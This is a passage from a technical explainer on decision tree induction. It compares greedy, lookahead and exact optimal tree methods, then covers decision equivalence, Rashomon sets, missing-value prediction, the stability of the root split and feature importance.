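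Ordinary greedy learners have guarantees for monotone rules, in which raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. (Exclusive-or is not monotone, because when X<sub>1</sub> is 1, raising X<sub>2</sub> changes Y from 1 to 0.) For a monotone rule with all inputs equally likely, the feature with the highest gain is also the most influential, so ID3 and CART test the most influential feature, which is the choice the theory supports. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) shows that in this case they come within ε of the accuracy of the best balanced tree with s leaves, although their trees may be much larger.

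The larger a tree is, the harder it is to read. Blanc and colleagues constructed monotone rules for which every impurity-based learner needs a tree whose size grows faster than any fixed power of s. They consider this stronger evidence against greedy learning than exclusive-or, since real data are unlikely to resemble the two-coin example. The positive results assume that features are statistically independent, but recorded features such as age and blood pressure usually aren't.

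### Looking one test further ahead

A modest change is to judge each test by how much entropy it and the next test could remove together. Norton proposed a method of this kind in 1989. It solves the coin example because X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> together remove all the entropy, and no pair that includes X<sub>3</sub> does. But if the class depends in the same way on three coins (Y is 1 when the number of heads is odd), no two coins give any information about Y, and a learner that looks only one test ahead again tests the hint first.

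Looking ahead can make a tree worse. Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and pathology in decision tree induction*, report cases where their lookahead method built a substantially worse tree than the standard greedy method. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cite this paper in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*.

One reason this can happen is that the learner still minimises entropy, and lower entropy doesn't always mean fewer errors. Of the two tests on forty cases that entropy and Gini impurity ranked differently, the one that isolates five cases has the higher information gain but leaves 15 errors, while the other leaves 12. A lookahead learner may prefer a pair of tests that ends in the first kind of division to a pair that ends in the second, and if the tree has no room for further tests, it makes more errors. Greedy learners have the same weakness, but a learner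 that compares many more combinations has more chances to find one that lowers entropy without reducing errors. Some combinations will also score well only by chance, as with the 524,287 ways of dividing twenty categories.

Murthy and Salzberg also compared greedy trees with the known trees that had generated artificial data. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the average path in the greedy trees was close to the best possible length, but the longest path was about twice as long as it needed to be. So only a minority of cases went through many unnecessary tests.

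### Searching for the best whole tree

An exact method needs a score for finished trees. A common choice, which Babbar and colleagues use, is

score(T) = errors(T) / N + λ × leaves(T)

where N is the number of training cases and λ is a penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.05, an extra leaf has to correct at least 5% of the cases to be worth adding, or one case in twenty. The tree with the lowest score is the optimal sparse tree for that penalty.

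The fastest methods combine branch and bound, which discards a candidate as soon as it provably can't be the best, with dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Here is the search on the twenty coin cases, with λ = 0.05 and at most two tests on a path.

1. A single leaf gets ten cases wrong and scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. This is the score to beat. Any tree with a test has at least two leaves, so it can't score below 0.10.
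2. Try X<sub>3</sub> at the root. It leaves two groups of ten cases, and each group is now a smaller problem with one test allowed. As a leaf, a group has four errors and costs 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Testing a coin within it corrects no errors and adds a leaf, so it costs 0.30. The best tree that starts with X<sub>3</sub> therefore scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.
3. Try X<sub>1</sub>. Each group of ten would cost 0.30 as a leaf, but testing X<sub>2</sub> gives two pure leaves that cost 0.10 together. No tree with a test can cost less, so the search of that group stops. The total for both groups is 0.20, which is the new score to beat.
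4. Try X<sub>2</sub>. Both of its groups contain a mix of classes, so each must cost at least 0.10, and the total can't be below 0.20. The search discards X<sub>2</sub> without solving either group.

If the search had started with X<sub>1</sub>, it would have discarded X<sub>3</sub> in the same way, by comparing bounds.

Storing answers saves work because different sequences of tests often lead to the same group. The cases with X<sub>1</sub> = 0 and X<sub>2</sub> = 1 are the same five cases whichever coin is tested first, and a group defined by three tests can be reached in six orders. The method solves the group once and reuses the answer for all six, because the best subtree for a group depends only on the cases in it and the number of tests still allowed.

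The two trees have the same score, and the search put X<sub>1</sub> first only because it tried X<sub>1</sub> before X<sub>2</sub>. An exact search can rule out X<sub>3</sub> as a root, but it gives no reason to prefer one coin over the other.

### How the penalty changes the root

In this example, the weak hint is not the root of the optimal tree at any penalty λ. The four-leaf tree is optimal if λ is below 1/6, and a single leaf is optimal above that. With a stronger hint, whether the hint becomes the root depends on λ. If X<sub>3</sub> agrees with Y 80% of the time, the tree that tests only X<sub>3</sub> scores 0.20 + 2λ, the tree that tests both coins scores 4λ, and a single leaf scores 0.50 + λ.

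| Penalty per leaf | Root of the best tree |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> |
| between 0.1 and 0.3 | X<sub>3</sub> |
| above 0.3 | none (a single leaf) |

The data are the same in all three rows. When the penalty per leaf is small, the best first test is one that is useless alone but prepares for a second test. A large penalty rules out the second test, so the feature that is most informative by itself should come first. A limit on depth has a similar effect. If only one test is allowed, X<sub>3</sub> is again the best choice. Penalties in practice are much smaller than in this toy example. Babbar and colleagues mostly compared methods at values of λ from 0.001 to 0.02, where an extra leaf has to correct between one case in a thousand and one in fifty.

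### Faster bounds, and what still takes too long

Much of the recent work on exact search looks for better criteria for stopping early. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (November 2026) stops splitting a branch when its remaining error is no greater than the penalty for one more split, because no split could then reduce the error by more than the penalty it adds. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) uses dynamic programming within a different kind of optimiser, relying on the fact that fixing a test also fixes which cases enter each of its two branches.

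*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses another shortcut for thresholds on numeric features. Suppose the best tree with a threshold of 50 on age makes 30 more errors than the best tree found so far, and moving the threshold to 52 sends ten cases to the other branch. That move can remove at most ten errors, so a threshold of 52 can't produce a better tree than the best so far. The search therefore skips 52 and the other thresholds close to 50.

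The first exact algorithms could handle only a few hundred cases, according to van der Linden and colleagues, and current ones can handle hundreds of thousands. Babbar and colleagues note that current algorithms still struggle with hundreds or thousands of features, or with deep trees. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), stopping a dynamic-programming search early typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

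### How much accuracy does greed cost?

Babbar and colleagues put the gap between greedy and optimal trees at 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and as much as 10 points on some datasets. Earlier studies disagreed about the average. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees beat CART by 1 to 2%, but Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in 2021 that CART often did better than the optimal methods.

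Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed the earlier comparisons and found that the two sides had mostly tested the methods under different conditions. Papers that favoured optimal trees usually gave both methods the same depth limit. In the 2021 comparison, however, the greedy trees could be up to 30 levels deep, while one of the optimal methods had such a high penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore think the claim of a 1 to 2% advantage should be qualified with "for a given depth limit". In their own experiments on 109 real datasets, optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate. They see compactness as the main benefit and consider the accuracy only competitive.

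More data doesn't close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. In experiments, greedy trees with a depth limit still failed to recover the optimal tree as the training set grew. Without a limit, they matched or exceeded its accuracy but were always much larger.

The same study also explains why tree learners measure information gain. Van der Linden and colleagues trained trees of up to four levels with several scores, once greedily and once by exact search. Greedy trees were significantly more accurate with entropy or Gini impurity than with a plain count of errors. With exact search, however, minimising entropy over the whole tree gave significantly worse accuracy on new cases than minimising errors directly. Exact search evaluates the finished tree, so it can simply count the errors. A greedy learner chooses each test without looking ahead, and, as with the *Titanic* passengers, a useful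 split may correct no errors until later tests follow it. For such a learner, the most informative test is a good guess at which split will prove useful later.

### SPLIT: search at the top, greed at the bottom

If greedy choices do most harm near the root, a learner could search carefully there and save time further down. This is the idea behind SPLIT, the method that Babbar and colleagues introduced. The user sets a limit on the tree's depth and a smaller lookahead depth. SPLIT then works in two stages:

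- It searches all arrangements of tests down to the lookahead depth by branch and bound. For each group of cases at that depth, it grows a greedy subtree and uses the subtree's score as the group's cost. The best top part is the one that gives the lowest total.
- It keeps that top part, discards the greedy subtrees, and runs an exact search on each group to replace them.

The saving is large because the number of subproblems multiplies with every level. With k yes-or-no features, a full search to depth d may face about (2k)<sup>d</sup> of them. For 50 features and five levels, that is 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion. A lookahead depth of two reduces this to 100<sup>2</sup>, or ten thousand, although each needs a greedy subtree. According to the theory, the search is fastest at a lookahead depth of (d − 1)/2 when there are many features. The main experiments used this setting, which is two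 levels out of five.

On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while GOSDT, an exact method, took about 1,000. The scores on test data were similar. Across the experiments, SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than competing methods. When the penalty was high and the best tree was tiny, however, all the methods finished in about a second, and SPLIT could be slightly slower.

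A variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead. It tries every feature at the root, completes each tree greedily, keeps the best root and then repeats the procedure in each branch. It runs in polynomial time and took about a second on the bicycle data. Babbar and colleagues proved that its score on the training set can never be worse than that of a greedy tree built under the same constraints. The greedy root is one of the candidates, so LicketySPLIT either keeps it or finds a root that leads to a better-scoring tree, and the same argument applies at every later step. This guarantee, which older lookahead methods lacked, comes from scoring completed trees by their errors and size instead of scoring the next split by its entropy.

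A greedy tree can also do much worse than SPLIT. For any small ε, Babbar and colleagues construct data on which SPLIT reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε while a greedy tree of the same depth gets at most 1/2 + ε. Their version for LicketySPLIT resembles the coin example and uses 2d yes-or-no features. In a fraction 1 − ε of cases, the class is the exclusive-or of x<sub>1</sub> and the majority vote of x<sub>2</sub> to x<sub>d</sub>. In the remaining cases, it is the majority vote of the other d features.

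None of the first d features is informative on its own, while each of the others gives a slight gain. A greedy learner therefore uses all d levels for the others, and its tree does barely better than a coin toss. LicketySPLIT also tries x<sub>1</sub> at the root. After that split, x<sub>2</sub> to x<sub>d</sub> become highly informative, so even a greedy learner picks them from there on, and the completed tree is almost always right.

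The proof for SPLIT uses a monotone rule instead of exclusive-or, so the failure doesn't depend on features that cancel each other out. These are still artificial data, built to make greedy learners fail. They show that the gap can be large, but the averages on real data are a better guide to what usually happens.

### Where near-optimal trees agree with the greedy choice

Babbar and colleagues tested whether greedy choices are safer lower in a tree. For each of six datasets, they collected the Rashomon set, which contains all trees whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. They then calculated the share of tests at each level, from the root (level 0) to level 3, that were greedy, meaning that they had the highest information gain for the cases that reached them. They did this for a range of penalties and tolerances.

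The share generally rose with depth. The trend was especially clear in two datasets on reoffending, COMPAS and Netherlands, and in one on forest cover. The results appear as a heat map without printed percentages, so they show the direction of the trend better than its precise rate.

The trend is partly to be expected, because when only one more test is allowed, there is no later test to prepare for, and the best choice is usually close to the greedy one. A low share at the root also doesn't prove that the greedy root is bad. Barring ties, only one feature has the highest gain at the root on a given dataset. If ten features can each be the root of a near-optimal tree, most of the trees will count as non-greedy at level 0, even though the greedy root is one of the ten.

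The appendix has a second measurement that avoids this problem because it compares losses instead of choices. For each subtree of a near-optimal tree, Babbar and colleagues grew a greedy tree with the same number of leaves on the same cases and measured the difference in loss. They then counted the trees in which the average difference shrank at every step from root to leaves. Every dataset had such near-optimal trees, even at low penalties, and they were more common at high penalties. This shows that there are good trees for a method that is greedy only near the leaves to find, but not that every good tree follows the pattern.

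The second stage of SPLIT gives a more direct estimate of how much training accuracy a tree loses when its lower tests are chosen greedily. Replacing the greedy subtrees with optimal ones raised training accuracy by at most about one percentage point on the bicycle data, and by less on the other five datasets.

### Considering a few candidates

*Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler compromise called Top-k, in which the learner considers the k highest-scoring tests at each step instead of only the first. It builds a tree from each, using the same procedure for the branches, and keeps the most accurate one. With k = 1 this is ordinary greedy learning, and with k equal to the number of features it is an exact search.

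For every k, there are data on which Top-(k + 1) is almost always right and Top-k is barely better than chance at the same depth. The coins illustrate the case of k = 1. Top-2 considers X<sub>3</sub> and one of the coins, and the tree that starts with the coin is much more accurate. But this works because there are only three features. With a hundred irrelevant features added, their accidental gains would be about as large as those of the coins, and a coin would reach the top two only by luck. SPLIT avoids this problem by trying every feature near the root.

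Top-k's worst-case running time is proportional to (2k)<sup>h</sup> for a tree of depth h, so with five levels, k = 2 multiplies the greedy bound by 32 and k = 8 by 32,768. On real data, Top-8 sometimes matched the test accuracy of an exact method, and Top-k could handle larger datasets than the exact methods. Babbar and colleagues object that Top-k searches equally hard at every level, when the top of the tree needs more searching.

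### Reading the root of a greedy tree

Readers notice the root test first, and it is the only test applied to every case. More tests follow it than any other, but a greedy learner chooses it without considering them. A reader who concludes from a greedy tree that "the decision starts from X<sub>3</sub>" may have learned only that X<sub>3</sub> had the highest gain when considered alone.

A tree's good accuracy is weak evidence that its first test was well chosen. When Babbar and colleagues varied SPLIT's lookahead depth, the training score changed by only one or two thousandths on four of six datasets. Trees can therefore perform almost equally well even when their top tests were chosen with very different amounts of care.

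It takes fairly little work to check whether another feature would make a better first test, by doing the first step of LicketySPLIT by hand. This means putting each of the other features at the root in turn, letting the usual software grow the rest of the tree, and comparing the finished trees by errors and number of leaves. On the twenty coin cases, this would immediately show that X<sub>3</sub> is not the best feature to test first, and it would produce two perfect trees, one starting with X<sub>1</sub> and one with X<sub>2</sub>.

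## Could an equally good classifier test in a different order?

The two trees for "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" test different features first but give the same prediction for each of the four possible inputs, so the predictions alone don't reveal which tree made them.

McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, call this relation decision equivalence. Two trees T and T′ are decision equivalent if

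T(x) = T′(x) for every possible input x

This includes kinds of case that nobody has recorded yet, so whether two trees are equivalent doesn't depend on the training set.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate without giving the same answer in every case. Quinlan's mornings could produce either of two trees, depending on how a tie is broken. Both trees fit the data equally well, but they are different rules because they classify some kinds of morning differently. Two trees that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases.

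Replacing a tree with a decision-equivalent one can change which tests come first, but it doesn't change anyone's result. An equally accurate tree may change some people's results, even though it makes the same number of mistakes.

### All the trees that are nearly as good

A learner usually returns one tree, but the Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best. Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The TreeFARMS algorithm can list the whole set when the trees are small.

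Decision-equivalent trees count separately in this set. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf and ε is 0.02. A tree with the same rule as the best tree but two more leaves makes the same errors and scores exactly 0.02 worse, so it still belongs to the set. One rule can therefore appear many times, with its tests in different orders or with superfluous tests added.

### Removing the order from a tree

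McTavish and colleagues counted rules instead of trees by converting each tree into a logical formula that has no evaluation order. Quinlan's tree, for example, uses three yes-or-no features if the overcast mornings are left out: outlook (sunny or rain), humidity (normal or high), and wind (calm or windy). The tree that starts with outlook then has four leaves, two below the humidity test and two below the wind test.

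Another tree starts with humidity and has six leaves:

- Normal: test the wind. Calm: suitable. Windy: test the outlook. Sunny: suitable. Rain: unsuitable.
- High: test the wind. Windy: unsuitable. Calm: test the outlook. Sunny: unsuitable. Rain: suitable.

It isn't obvious that these are the same rule. The conversion shows that they are, in four steps:

1. Write each "suitable" leaf as an AND of the conditions on its path, and join the leaves with OR. The outlook tree gives "(sunny and normal) or (rain and calm)". The humidity tree gives "(normal and calm) or (normal and windy and sunny) or (high and calm and rain)".
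2. List the kinds of morning that each formula covers. Both cover the same four of the eight: sunny-normal-calm, sunny-normal-windy, rain-normal-calm and rain-high-calm.
3. Merge any two kinds that differ in only one feature, and drop that feature. This leaves three conditions that no further merging can shorten: "sunny and normal", "rain and calm", and "normal and calm".
4. Keep the fewest conditions that still cover all four kinds. Only "sunny and normal" covers the windy sunny morning, and only "rain and calm" covers the humid rainy one. Together they cover everything, so "normal and calm" drops out.

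Steps 2 to 4 are the Quine-McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. Both trees reduce to "suitable if (sunny and normal) or (rain and calm)". The same procedure on the other leaves gives "unsuitable if (sunny and high) or (rain and windy)" for both trees. The formulas match, so the trees are decision equivalent.

The formula has no root, and a person can check its conditions in any order. But some orders take more tests than others. A tree for this rule needs at least six leaves if it starts with humidity, but only four if it starts with outlook. With "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", both orders need three leaves, so preferring smaller trees doesn't favor either one.

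Each condition from step 3 is a sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. For example, if humidity is normal and there is no wind, the morning is suitable in sunshine or rain. This reason is true, but step 4 discards it because the formula gives the same predictions without it. McTavish and colleagues also use a longer version of the formula, the Blake canonical form, which keeps every sufficient reason.

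### What the conversion guarantees

McTavish and colleagues prove several properties of the short formula:

- Faithfulness: on a case with no missing values, the formula gives the same prediction as the tree.
- Completeness: on a case with missing values, the formula gives a prediction if and only if every way of filling the gaps would lead the tree to that same prediction.
- Equivalence: two trees are decision equivalent if and only if their formulas are identical.

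They also prove that no condition in the formula contains a redundant feature, whereas a path in a tree can. The humidity tree applies all three tests to a sunny, windy morning with normal humidity, although sunny weather and normal humidity are enough to determine its class.

The proofs cover trees with yes-or-no tests and two classes, and they assume that every combination of answers is possible. That assumption can be false when two tests concern the same number. Suppose a rule predicts rearrest for everyone aged 30 or under, predicts none for everyone over 40, and uses prior convictions for people in between. One tree can first test whether someone is 30 or under, and another can first test whether someone is over 40. The trees agree about every person who could exist, but their formulas differ because the method also covers impossible people who are both 30 or under and over 40, whom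 the two trees would classify differently.

### How many near-optimal trees are really different?

The 2025 paper counted the trees in the Rashomon sets of several datasets, and the 2026 paper repeated some of the counts with a method that relates thresholds on the same feature. COMPAS contains records of 6,907 people and whether they were arrested within two years of leaving prison. Wisconsin contains measurements of 569 breast masses, some of them malignant. The trees had at most three tests on a path, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 0.02. (A caption in the 2026 paper gives the tolerance as 0.01, but its appendix and the 2025 paper both give 0.02.) The figures are averages over five parts of each dataset:

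| | COMPAS | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| All near-optimal trees | 12,785 | 24,052 |
| Without trivial splits | 3,913 | 11,990 |
| Distinct rules, if every combination of answers is possible | 2,135 | 4,657 |
| Distinct rules, with thresholds on the same feature related | 641 | 4,267 |

A trivial split is a final test that leads to the same prediction on both sides. Removing these splits is easy and accounts for most of the reduction on COMPAS, but about six trees remain for every distinct rule. These trees differ in the order of their tests, or contain redundant tests higher up that the simple filter misses. The counts don't show how many of the six start with different features.

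Relating the thresholds cuts the COMPAS figure by more than two-thirds but hardly changes the Wisconsin figure. This may be partly because many Wisconsin features depend on each other. The area, radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are separate features, and McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't relate them. Two trees that disagree only about nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter still count as different rules, so 4,267 may be too high.

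Duplicates make up a large part of the set, but many distinct rules remain without them. On COMPAS, 641 rules score within 0.02 of the best tree, and any two of them classify at least one possible person differently. Someone who asks why the tree tests age before prior convictions may be told both that the same rule could have used the other order and that hundreds of other rules would have scored almost as well.

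### Is the Quine-McCluskey step sound?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object to using Quine-McCluskey to compare trees, mainly because it can take too long. The method first lists every sufficient reason, and even a small tree can have a huge number of them. They construct a tree in which one case keeps its class as long as a final feature and at least one feature from each of r pairs stay fixed. Choosing one feature from each pair gives 2<sup>r</sup> sufficient reasons for that case alone, while the tree has only 6r + 3 nodes. With seven pairs, which make a tree of 45 nodes, a standard implementation hadn't finished after 150,000 seconds, or more than 41 hours.

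That tree is artificial, but the problem also occurs with real data. When McTavish and colleagues tried trees deeper than three levels, the simplification did not finish within twelve hours on COMPAS or on a dataset of wine ratings, and they had to relax it. The simplification was fast enough for the shallow trees in their counts.

The other objection is that the comparison can give a wrong verdict, because a rule may have more than one shortest formula. Take a rule that predicts "yes" unless three features all have the same value. It can be written in two equally short ways:

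- (X<sub>1</sub> and not X<sub>2</sub>) or (X<sub>2</sub> and not X<sub>3</sub>) or (X<sub>3</sub> and not X<sub>1</sub>)
- (X<sub>2</sub> and not X<sub>1</sub>) or (X<sub>3</sub> and not X<sub>2</sub>) or (X<sub>1</sub> and not X<sub>3</sub>)

If the program picks different formulas for two equivalent trees, it will report that the trees are different. McTavish and colleagues guard against this by sorting the conditions and requiring the program to break ties the same way every time, and their proof of the equivalence theorem relies on both safeguards. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the proof but doubt that ordinary software can guarantee consistent tie-breaking, though they don't report an actual wrong verdict. Because different rules never share a formula, an error could only make the count of distinct rules too high.

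Their alternative compares two trees directly. It pairs each path in one tree with each path in the other that ends in a different prediction, and checks whether any case could follow both paths in a pair. If so, the trees classify that case differently; otherwise, they are equivalent. The two trees for "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" have four such pairs. Each combines a "yes" path, which requires both features to be true, with a "no" path, which requires one of them to be false, so no case can follow both and the trees are equivalent. The check took less than eight minutes on a tree with 6,003 nodes.

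A Rashomon set needs many such checks, however. Comparing every pair among 12,785 trees would take about 82 million. The 2026 method avoids this by building up a short list of example cases that tell the known rules apart:

1. Run the next tree on the example cases. If its pattern of predictions is new, the tree must be a new rule, so keep it.
2. If the pattern matches that of a tree already kept, compare the two trees directly, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev do.
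3. If the comparison finds a case on which they differ, keep both trees and add that case to the list. If it finds none, discard the new tree.

The method answers both objections because it needs at most one direct comparison per tree and never has to minimise a formula. The direct comparison also tracks the range of values each feature can still take, so it excludes impossible cases, such as a person who is both under 30 and over 40. McTavish and colleagues found the method several orders of magnitude faster than either earlier approach on large sets.

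Unlike the 2025 formula, this method's output is again a collection of trees, each with an evaluation order. If the program goes through the Rashomon set from the best score to the worst, it keeps a smallest tree for each rule, because equivalent trees make the same errors and their scores differ only in the leaf penalties. But when two equivalent trees are equally small, as with "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", it keeps whichever comes first in the list.

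### Predicting when some values are missing

The order of the tests matters in practice when part of a case's record is missing. Suppose X<sub>2</sub> is false and X<sub>1</sub> is unknown. Under the rule, the answer is "no" whatever the value of X<sub>1</sub>. A person following the tree that starts with X<sub>2</sub> reaches that answer at the first test, but a person following the tree that starts with X<sub>1</sub> can't get past the root.

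If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, and each value is missing half the time, a tree for this rule gives a prediction in 3/8 of cases, whichever feature it tests first. The order-free formula gives a prediction in 4/8 of cases, a third more, because it can also use the second feature when the first is missing.

McTavish and colleagues ran this comparison on real data, using scikit-learn trees with up to three tests on a path. They deleted values at random and counted the cases that each method could classify without guessing the missing values. With half of the values missing, the order-free form classified 2.4 times as many cases on COMPAS as walking through the tree did, 2.6 times as many on Wisconsin, 3.4 times as many on a shopping coupon dataset, and 3.9 times as many on the wine ratings. By the completeness theorem, the tree would have made the same predictions with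 the full record, whatever the missing values were.

The deletions were somewhat unrealistic. The experiment removed each yes-or-no test separately, so it could hide whether a person was under 30 but not whether they were under 40. In practice, when a person's age is missing, both answers are missing. When the researchers deleted whole features instead, the order-free form could classify fewer cases, but still a substantial share.

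This benefit doesn't require the formula. An appendix to the same paper describes a simpler procedure, which follows every branch whenever a test has no answer and makes a prediction if all the leaves reached agree. (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that earlier papers had already solved this problem.) For a morning with unknown outlook, normal humidity and no wind, Quinlan's full tree leads to "suitable" on all three branches from the root. The procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the number of leaves. Hospitals and other users could apply it to the trees they already have.

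Having many near-optimal trees also helps when feature values are missing. If a user may pick any tree in the Rashomon set for each incomplete case, then for most cases at least one tree can classify the case, even when more than half of the values are missing. Accuracy on those cases was similar to that of the best tree with complete data.

### How often the root changes

Even a learner with fixed settings can produce different orders, because its training set could easily have contained other cases. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, measured how much this matters on six medical datasets. They drew many training samples with replacement from each dataset, grew CART trees with various depth limits and minimum leaf sizes, and recorded which feature each tree tested first:

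| Prediction | Cases | Cases with the outcome (approx.) | Most common root | Share of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after a spleen injury | 35,954 | 2,190 | coma score | 100% |
| Use of a balloon to stop severe bleeding | 10,000 | 3,130 | pulse rate | 81% |
| Pacemaker after a heart valve replacement | 2,148 | 330 | heart conduction defect | 63% |
| Blood clot after vein treatment | 21,549 | 340 | share of red cells in the blood | 60% |
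| Return of a sarcoma | 930 | 150 | tumour grade | 47% |
| Malignant breast mass | 569 | 210 | largest perimeter of the nuclei | 39% |

In two of the six datasets, then, fewer than half the trees had the most common root. The learner's settings probably explain little of this variation. A depth limit doesn't affect which test a greedy learner puts at the root, although a minimum leaf size can rule out some tests.

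The root was most stable in the two datasets with thousands of outcomes and least stable in the two with the fewest. The total number of cases predicts stability less well. The blood clot dataset is the second largest, but only 1.6% of its patients had a clot, so the learner had few positive cases. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the breast cancer features overlap heavily, which makes it more likely that several are almost equally good choices for the root.

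*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes how a near tie between two features changes the tree. In one sample, X<sub>1</sub> is slightly better than X<sub>2</sub>, so the learner puts it at the top and X<sub>1</sub> masks X<sub>2</sub>. In another sample from the same source, X<sub>2</sub> is slightly better and masks X<sub>1</sub>. Everything below the root depends on that choice, because each feature divides the cases differently. Outlook and humidity were almost tied in this way under the gain ratio.

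### A new order or a new rule?

A tree's root can change even when its rule stays the same. Suppose the true class is "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", and the two features are independent and equally often true. By symmetry, each is equally likely to have the higher gain in a random sample, so about half of the trees will test X<sub>1</sub> first and half X<sub>2</sub>, however large the samples are. Once the samples contain every combination of the two features' values, all of the trees will make the same predictions.

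In the breast cancer data, by contrast, a tree that first tests the perimeter of the nuclei and one that first tests the number of dents in their outline may well be different rules. The percentages in the table don't separate these two kinds of change, but checking whether the resampled trees classify every possible input the same way would.

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) instead measures the effect on predictions. It defines structural regret as the variation in a case's predicted probability caused by resampling changing the tree's structure. It proves that this variation disappears as the dataset grows, provided that the learner's predictions converge. A learner can meet that condition even if the order of its tests never stabilizes. In the "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" example, structural regret falls to zero while the feature at the root keeps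 changing.

In experiments, *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary decision trees with representative trees, which are single trees built to resemble a whole random forest. Across different parts of the data, the representative trees used almost exactly the same features, while the ordinary trees varied much more. Yet the two kinds of tree made about equally stable predictions, with those of the ordinary trees very slightly more stable. Unstable structure is therefore a bigger problem for people who read a tree than for people who only use its predictions.

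### Making trees more stable

Bertsimas and Digalakis use the sarcoma data to show the problem this creates for people who read the trees. They trained one tree on half of the records and another on all of them, as a hospital might after seeing more patients. They used standard cross-validation, which picks the settings that predict best on held-out cases. The first tree had four levels and five features, and the second had two levels and two features. A doctor who had learned to use the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

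Their remedy is to grow many trees and choose one that resembles the others:

1. Grow a collection of trees on resampled versions of an initial part of the data.
2. Grow a second collection in the same way on all the data.
3. For each tree in the second collection, calculate its average distance from the trees in the first, and measure how well it predicts on held-out cases.
4. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one of these measures and at least equals on the other. Choose from the few that remain, usually about five.

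The distance measure matches up the paths of two trees and compares the range of each feature on the matched paths, as well as the predicted class. The order of tests within a path doesn't affect the distance, but the order of tests in the whole tree can. For example, the two trees for "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" have a distance above zero, because one has a "no" leaf that covers every case where X<sub>1</sub> is false, and the other has one that covers every case where X<sub>2</sub> is false.

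On the sarcoma data, this method chose trees that tested the same features before and after the new records arrived. Only one threshold moved, by about 7% of the feature's range. A small shift in a threshold reclassifies a few patients but doesn't change the order of the tests. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes more generally between how reliably a learner picks a feature and how reliably it then picks the threshold.

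Bertsimas and Digalakis found that, averaged over the six datasets, the most stable tree was 38% closer to the initial collection than the most accurate tree. But its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.76 instead of 0.80. It still had a higher average AUC than the cross-validated tree, which represents normal practice, on three of the six datasets. It was also smaller than the most accurate tree, with about 44 nodes instead of 56.

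Other remedies change the way the tree grows:

- Changing the criterion costs nothing. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated or a Property that can be Managed?* (2026) reports that trees grown with the Gini criterion performed as well as those grown with entropy and were clearly more stable. These trees came from very small training sets, of around 50 labelled cases, where entropy reacts strongly to small changes in the frequency of rare outcomes.
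- An exact search may help a little. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which deals with trees that predict the time until an event such as death, found that optimal trees were generally slightly more stable than greedy ones when the training data changed.
- More data can settle close contests, where it is available. *Approximation Trees* (2018) studied surrogate trees, which learn to imitate another model and can ask it to label as many new cases as they need. With a fixed number of cases, almost every one of 100 six-level trees had a unique structure. When the learner kept adding cases until it was confident of each split, a few structures dominated.

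None of these methods can find a uniquely correct order for a rule that doesn't have one. For "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", a learner could make the root perfectly stable by breaking ties alphabetically, but X<sub>1</sub> would then come first only because of its name.

A stable root can also be a bad choice. Given plenty of data on the two coins and the weak hint, a greedy learner would put the hint at the root in almost every sample.

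## Is a feature that is tested early an important one?

A feature can come first in nearly every tree and still be unimportant, as the weak hint shows. That case is extreme, and ranking features by how early a tree tests them is often roughly right. But a feature can be important to a model's predictions across all cases or to its prediction for one particular case. An early position is an unreliable sign of the first kind of importance and an even less reliable sign of the second.

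### Gini importance

The most convenient measure across all cases is Gini importance. Each split lowers the Gini impurity of the cases that reach it. The learner multiplies this fall by the share of all cases that reach the split, and adds up the results for every split on the same feature:

importance(v) = Σ<sub>splits t on v</sub> (n<sub>t</sub> / N) × (fall in impurity at t)

Here n<sub>t</sub> is the number of cases that reach split t, and N is the total number of cases. For a forest, the score is the average over the trees. Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees* that the score requires no computation beyond training.

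Take the rule "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", with each feature true half the time, and the tree that tests X<sub>1</sub> first:

1. One case in four is a "yes", so the impurity at the root is 1 − (1/4)<sup>2</sup> − (3/4)<sup>2</sup> = 0.375.
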